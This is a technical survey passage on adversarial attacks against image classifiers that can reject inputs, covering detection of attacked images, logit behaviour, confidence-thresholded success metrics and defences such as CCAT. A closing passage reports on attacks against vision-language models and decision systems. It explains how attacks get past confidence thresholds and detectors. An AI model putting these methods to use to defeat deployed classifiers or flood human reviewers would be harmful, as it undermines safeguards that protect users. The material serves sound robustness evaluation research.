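CE-sign images were the easiest to detect overall, and CE and M-logit images were the hardest. This order doesn't match the order of their logits, since CE-sign can't raise the target's logit much once the softmax saturates. CE-sign images were probably easy to detect because moving every pixel value by the same amount leaves a distinctive texture. The size of the changes may matter too, since it differed between the losses.

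Which attack is easier to detect depends on the detector. In the 2019 tests, Carlini–Wagner reached higher logits than BIM on all three datasets, so its most optimised images are further above a logit threshold. In the 2020 tests, the pixel patterns of the BIM-style loss were easier to recognise than those of the Carlini–Wagner-style loss.

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that training on adversarial images is an effective way to detect them on ImageNet. They tested the detectors on attacks that the detectors had trained on and that were not designed to evade them. An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the attack's loss, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with a different detector. False alarms also matter when attacks are rare. If a detector flags 1% of clean images and one image in 1,000 is attacked, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

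### Are adversarial logits higher or lower than normal?

The 2019 threshold works only if adversarial images have unusually high logits. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found the opposite on MNIST. The highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified clean images, compared with 10.8 for adversarial images made with BIM, 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. They suggest that attacks can gain confidence more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising the target's.

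*Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) ran PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The attack raised the average of the 1,000 logits in most cases.

These findings can all be true, partly because the attacks stop at different points. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where two classes are almost tied, so its top logit is low. The 2019 attacks by Ozbulak and colleagues continued long after the label had changed. Their figures also describe the most extreme image out of hundreds, while Aigrain and Detyniecki give averages. On MNIST, the typical logit for an adversarial image can be lower than for a genuine one, even if the highest adversarial logit is above the threshold.

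The studies also measure different things. The top logit can rise while the average falls if the attack lowers the logits of most other classes. The datasets and networks differ as well, so we can't tell from these three studies how much each factor contributes.

Over-optimised images have high logits and DeepFool images have low ones, so a detector that flags only one of these will miss the other. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small network on all the logits to detect the classifier's errors. On a CIFAR-10 classifier attacked with BIM, the network's AUROC was 0.979. Softmax confidence scored only 0.144, because it was usually higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Against DeepFool, softmax confidence did better than the network, at 0.950 to 0.890, because the attack produces low-confidence predictions.

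The full set of logits can even reveal the original label. Li and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to recover it from the logits of a ResNet-50 under PGD attack. The network succeeded 75.4% of the time, compared with 41.9% without the hidden layer. They found that attacks leave traces in the logits of the same few classes, whichever wrong class the model predicts. However, the network was tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on, and an attacker who knew about it could try to remove those traces. The shift in the average logit may be the easiest to remove, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the prediction.

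## How is success measured when the classifier may refuse to answer?

Some classifiers can refuse to label an image. The simplest kind gives a label only if its highest softmax probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the image, perhaps passing it to a person. An attack then succeeds only if the classifier gives the image a wrong label with a probability that reaches the threshold.

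Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 images. Attack A is a minimum-norm attack that fools the classifier on every image, always with a confidence of 0.55. Attack B maximises confidence within a perturbation budget and fools the classifier on 70 images, always at 0.95.

| Threshold | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0% |

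A stopped as soon as the label changed, so its 0% doesn't show that the classifier can resist a minimum-norm attack. If A is Carlini–Wagner, the experimenter can raise κ, the logit margin that the attack aims for. By the earlier bound linking margins to log-odds, a margin of about 4.4 is always enough for a confidence of 0.9 with ten classes, and about 9.1 is enough with 1,000. Raising κ will make the changes to the images larger, though, so some may no longer fit within the budget.

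### Success–failure curves and MaxConfidence

In 2018 Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed judging classifiers that can refuse to answer by plotting two rates as a curve over all confidence thresholds. The classifier's success rate is the share of clean images that it accepts and labels correctly, and its failure rate is the share of attacked images that it accepts and labels wrongly. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. If raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the failure rate from 70% to 20% but also cuts the success rate from 90% to 60%, the curve shows both changes, and the reader can decide whether the drop in failures justifies the drop in successes.

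Two attacks on the same model share clean success rates, so the stronger attack at a given threshold is the one that causes more failures.

The MaxConfidence attack targets each wrong class in turn, raises that class's probability as far as it can within the perturbation budget, and keeps the image with the highest probability. With ten classes, this takes nine runs per image. According to the documentation for CleverHans' *attacks module*, the procedure gives the optimal failure rate for every confidence threshold above 0.5 if the underlying optimiser is optimal.

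A class with a probability above 0.5 must be the top class, so if the highest probability that any wrong class can reach is 0.93, the attacker can cause an accepted error at every threshold from just above 0.5 to 0.93 and at none above that. One stored image is enough for that whole part of the curve, so the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold.

Below 0.5 this can fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and the attack can reach two images:

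| | True class | Best wrong class | Third class | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Image 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Accepted, correct |
| Image 2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 | Accepted, wrong |

MaxConfidence keeps image 1, because 0.45 is higher than 0.36, and misses the error.

The condition on the optimiser is harder to meet. If the logits are linear in the pixel values, the cross-entropy of a target class is a convex function of the image, so gradient descent can find the optimum. For deep networks, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it, so the measured failure rate is only a lower bound on the true one.

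### Which adversarial image should the experimenter keep?

The per-image worst case described earlier counts an attack as successful on an image if any of several attacks fools the classifier. With a threshold, the experimenter also has to choose which adversarial image to keep. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this combination "attack bundling" and recommends keeping the error with the highest confidence. For example, if attack A causes errors with confidence 0.95 on one image and 0.60 on another, and attack B causes errors with confidence 0.70 and 0.92 on the same images, then at a threshold of 0.9 each attack succeeds on one image and the bundle succeeds on both.

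Knowing the threshold can help an attacker with a batch of images, because the attacker can stop working on images that have already passed it and use the remaining queries on the others. It doesn't help with a single image, as long as the threshold is at least one half.

Goodfellow tried bundling on an MNIST model with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. PGD with 1,000 small steps was stronger than PGD with 40 larger ones. Bundling both with random noise was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone, and adding several restarts helped further.

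Ordinary attack code may fail to return the image that the experimenter needs, which is one misclassified with enough confidence to be accepted. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks has changed the label, even if the confidence is only 0.55. A program that keeps the image with the highest cross-entropy can also miss an image that would be accepted. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier rejects an image with probabilities of 0.02 for the true class and 0.49 for each of two wrong classes, which has a cross-entropy of 3.9. It accepts an image with 0.08 for the true class and 0.91 for a wrong one, although the cross-entropy is only 2.5.

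### A network trained to be unsure under attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed a defence around rejection. Their method, CCAT, first posted in 2019, trains a network to lose confidence as an image moves away from a training image in an adversarial direction. For each attacked training image, the target probability of the true class is

$$\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

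and the other classes share the rest equally. With ten classes, the target is 1 for an unchanged image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.101 at half of it, which is almost a uniform guess. The network may still give the wrong label, but the threshold should catch it.

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold using 1,000 held-out clean images, choosing a value that accepts at least 99% of those the network classified correctly. They don't use the attacks to choose this value, so the experimenter can't tune the threshold to a particular attack. However, the value depends on about ten images, so another set of 1,000 might give a slightly different threshold.

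They then measure robust error among accepted images. Write $x'$ for the attacked version of $x$. Let $a(x)=1$ if the classifier accepts $x$, and $w(x)=1$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it wrongly. Otherwise they are 0. The confidence-thresholded robust error is

$$\text{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_x\max\{w(x),w(x')\}}{\sum_x\max\{a(x),a(x')\}}$$

At $\tau=0$ the classifier accepts every image, so this measure equals one minus robust accuracy. Suppose that at a higher threshold it accepts 900 of 1,000 clean images and labels all 900 correctly. An attack then causes accepted errors on 360 of these and on 20 of the 100 images it had rejected. The measure divides these 380 errors by 920, the 900 accepted images plus those 20, which gives 41.3%. Goodfellow's failure rate divides by all 1,000 images and would be 38%.

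Stutz and colleagues chose $x'$ for each image by running seven attacks with up to 50 restarts each and keeping the adversarial example with the highest confidence. Their main attack, PGD-Conf, maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class. It undoes any step that doesn't raise that probability and then shrinks the step size.

The threshold can reverse a comparison of defences. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, PGD-Conf caused errors on 91.0% of images for the CCAT network and 56.9% for an ordinary adversarially trained one without the threshold. With it, the error rates were 38.5% for CCAT and 54.9% for the other network. AttackBench's C3 network also learned to give attacked images low confidence, but AttackBench counts every wrong label, so its scores don't show which attacks would get past a threshold.

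The table gives the thresholded robust error over all the attacks. AT is adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, as in CCAT. Both methods used only $L_\infty$ attacks in training, at the smaller budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other datasets.

| Attack | MNIST: AT | MNIST: CCAT | SVHN: AT | SVHN: CCAT | CIFAR-10: AT | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
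| $L_\infty$, training budget | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| $L_\infty$, larger budget | 100.0% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $L_2$ | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $L_1$ | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| $L_0$ | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT did worse than AT on the training attack for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much better on most of the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, a stricter threshold that accepted only 95% of the correctly classified clean images lowered CCAT's error on the training attack only slightly, from 68.4% to 66.0%.

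### Were the attacks on CCAT strong enough?

CCAT is hard to attack, so a low error could mean that the search failed. These are the results of single runs on SVHN:

| PGD-Conf setting | AT | CCAT |
|---|---:|---:|
| 300 steps, without undoing bad steps | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| 200 steps, undoing bad steps | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps, undoing bad steps | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 steps, undoing bad steps | 50.1% | 23.3% |
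| 2,000 steps, undoing bad steps, random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |

The other runs started from the original image. Stopping at 200 steps would have put CCAT's error at 5%, but all the attacks together reached 39.1%. The jump between 200 and 1,000 steps probably comes from the flat region that training creates, where small changes to the image barely alter the probabilities.

Even the full set of attacks missed many errors. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by at most 0.03 gives an $L_2$ length of at most $0.03\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.66, which is within the $L_2$ budget of 2. Every change allowed in the first row of the results table was also allowed in the $L_2$ row, so a perfect $L_2$ attack would have found at least as many accepted errors. Yet CCAT's reported error falls from 68.4% in the first row to 52.2% in the $L_2$ row on CIFAR-10, and from 39.1% to 29.0%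 on SVHN. The denominators differ too little to explain these gaps, so at least part of CCAT's apparent resistance to $L_2$ attacks must be due to weak attacks.

Ordinary adversarial training can make a confidence threshold less useful. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 56.58% on clean images it classified correctly, but 75.00% on its errors under AutoAttack. A threshold that accepts 99% of the correct clean images can't be above about 57%, or their average confidence would be higher than reported. Since the errors average 75%, at least 41% of them must pass any such threshold. AutoAttack isn't designed to maximise confidence, so a MaxConfidence attack could probably get more errors accepted.

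### What does a refusal cost?

So far, rejecting an attacked image has not lowered the classifier's score. A classifier could therefore score well by rejecting every image that differs slightly from the original, although it should be able to recognise most of them. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found that CCAT came close to doing this. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it was robust on 75.50% of images if rejection counted as safe, and it rejected only 1.82% of clean images. But for 99.30% of images, it rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02.

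They therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is small. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an image counts as an error if either of these exists:

- a change of size up to $\alpha\epsilon$ that causes a wrong label or a rejection
- a change of size up to $\epsilon$ that causes an accepted wrong label

At $\alpha=0$, a rejection counts as an error only if the image is clean. At $\alpha=1$, any rejection within the budget counts as an error, which gives ordinary robust error.

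Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the classifier labels an image correctly for changes smaller than 2/255 but may reject it from there on. If no change within the budget produces an accepted error, the image counts as safe for $\alpha$ below 0.25 and as an error for $\alpha$ of 0.25 or more. Averaging over all $\alpha$ gives a loss of 0.75. This average is the correct total if the penalty for rejection falls linearly from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget. Other penalty functions weight the same curve differently.

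Measuring this curve requires two attacks, one to find confident errors and one to find the smallest change that causes a rejection. In the opening example, attack A caused no accepted errors, but it made the classifier reject every image. If its changes were tiny, A would be the stronger attack by this measure for most values of $\alpha$.

Chen and colleagues also prove how much rejection can help in a two-class problem. If any classifier is made to reject every image within 2/255 of its decision boundary, an attacker must cross the boundary and go another 2/255 beyond it to cause an accepted error. With a budget of 8/255, only images within 6/255 of the boundary are at risk, apart from those the classifier already got wrong. But the classifier also rejects clean images near the boundary, and small changes can push others into the rejection zone. At $\alpha=1$, its error can be as high as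 the original classifier's at a budget of 10/255. On CIFAR-10, their defence based on this analysis cut the total loss from wrong labels and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, both for the kind of attack used in training and for other kinds.

An attacker can also change which images the classifier accepts without changing any predicted label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes such an attack, which leaves accuracy unchanged and so has a success rate of zero in the usual sense. The paper measures the damage with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted images against the share of images accepted. Under the strongest version tested, about 20% of an EfficientNet's most confident predictions were wrong.

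The same issues arise with other kinds of AI systems. *JevBreak* (2026) tested seven decision-making systems with a threshold of 0.85. The attacks could steer only 0.3% to 4.9% of confident decisions past the threshold on four systems, but about 20% on two others. Even attacks that failed to steer the decision pushed 66% to 91% of attacked confident decisions below 0.85, enough to overwhelm the people who review them. A higher threshold would stop more wrong decisions but let an attacker send more cases to the reviewers.

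*VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misleading sequences of real photographs could make vision-language models accept false claims. It reports the usual success rate and a stricter one that requires a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Both rates keep abstentions and failed responses in the denominator, so a model's refusals can't inflate the attack's score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted more false claims than GPT-5.6-terra (63.75% against 60.44%), but far fewer with high confidence (29.67% against 53.53%). Hu and colleagues also plot the stricter rate against the confidence cutoff, much like the failure side of Goodfellow's curves, although their confidence is a number the model states in its response rather than a softmax probability.

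### Softmax, log-odds or the top logit?

For a given model, a threshold on softmax confidence accepts the same images as the matching threshold on log-odds (2.2 for a confidence of 0.9), until the confidence rounds to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, images with log-odds of 18 and 30 both get a confidence of 1, so a softmax threshold cannot separate them, but a log-odds threshold of 25 would accept only the second. The over-optimised images that Ozbulak and colleagues described would all pass any softmax threshold.

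A threshold on the top raw logit can accept quite different images:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Accepted at confidence 0.9 | Accepted at top logit 10 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 12, 11.5, 0 | 0.62 | No | Yes |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | Yes | No |

The attack should maximise whichever score the classifier uses to decide whether to answer. An attacker can pass a threshold on the top logit by raising the logits of two wrong classes together, but has to separate those logits to pass a softmax threshold.

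The effect of a fixed confidence threshold also depends on the scale of the logits. The cat photograph had a confidence of 0.665, 0.867 or 0.982 at three scales, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept it only at the third, although the three classifiers always assign the same label to a given image. Setting the threshold from clean images reduces this problem, and removes it if the threshold is on the logit margin, because rescaling multiplies every margin by the same number.

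Rescaling the logits can still change how softmax confidence ranks the images. In a ten-class example, the top logit for image P exceeds each of the other nine by 3, giving a confidence of 0.69. For image Q, it exceeds one other logit by 2.5 and the rest by far more, giving 0.92. Multiplying all the logits by 5 raises the log-odds of the top class to 12.8 for P and 12.5 for Q, so P now has the higher confidence. Two experimenters who both accept 99% of correctly classified clean images could therefore accept different attacked images if one had rescaled the logits.
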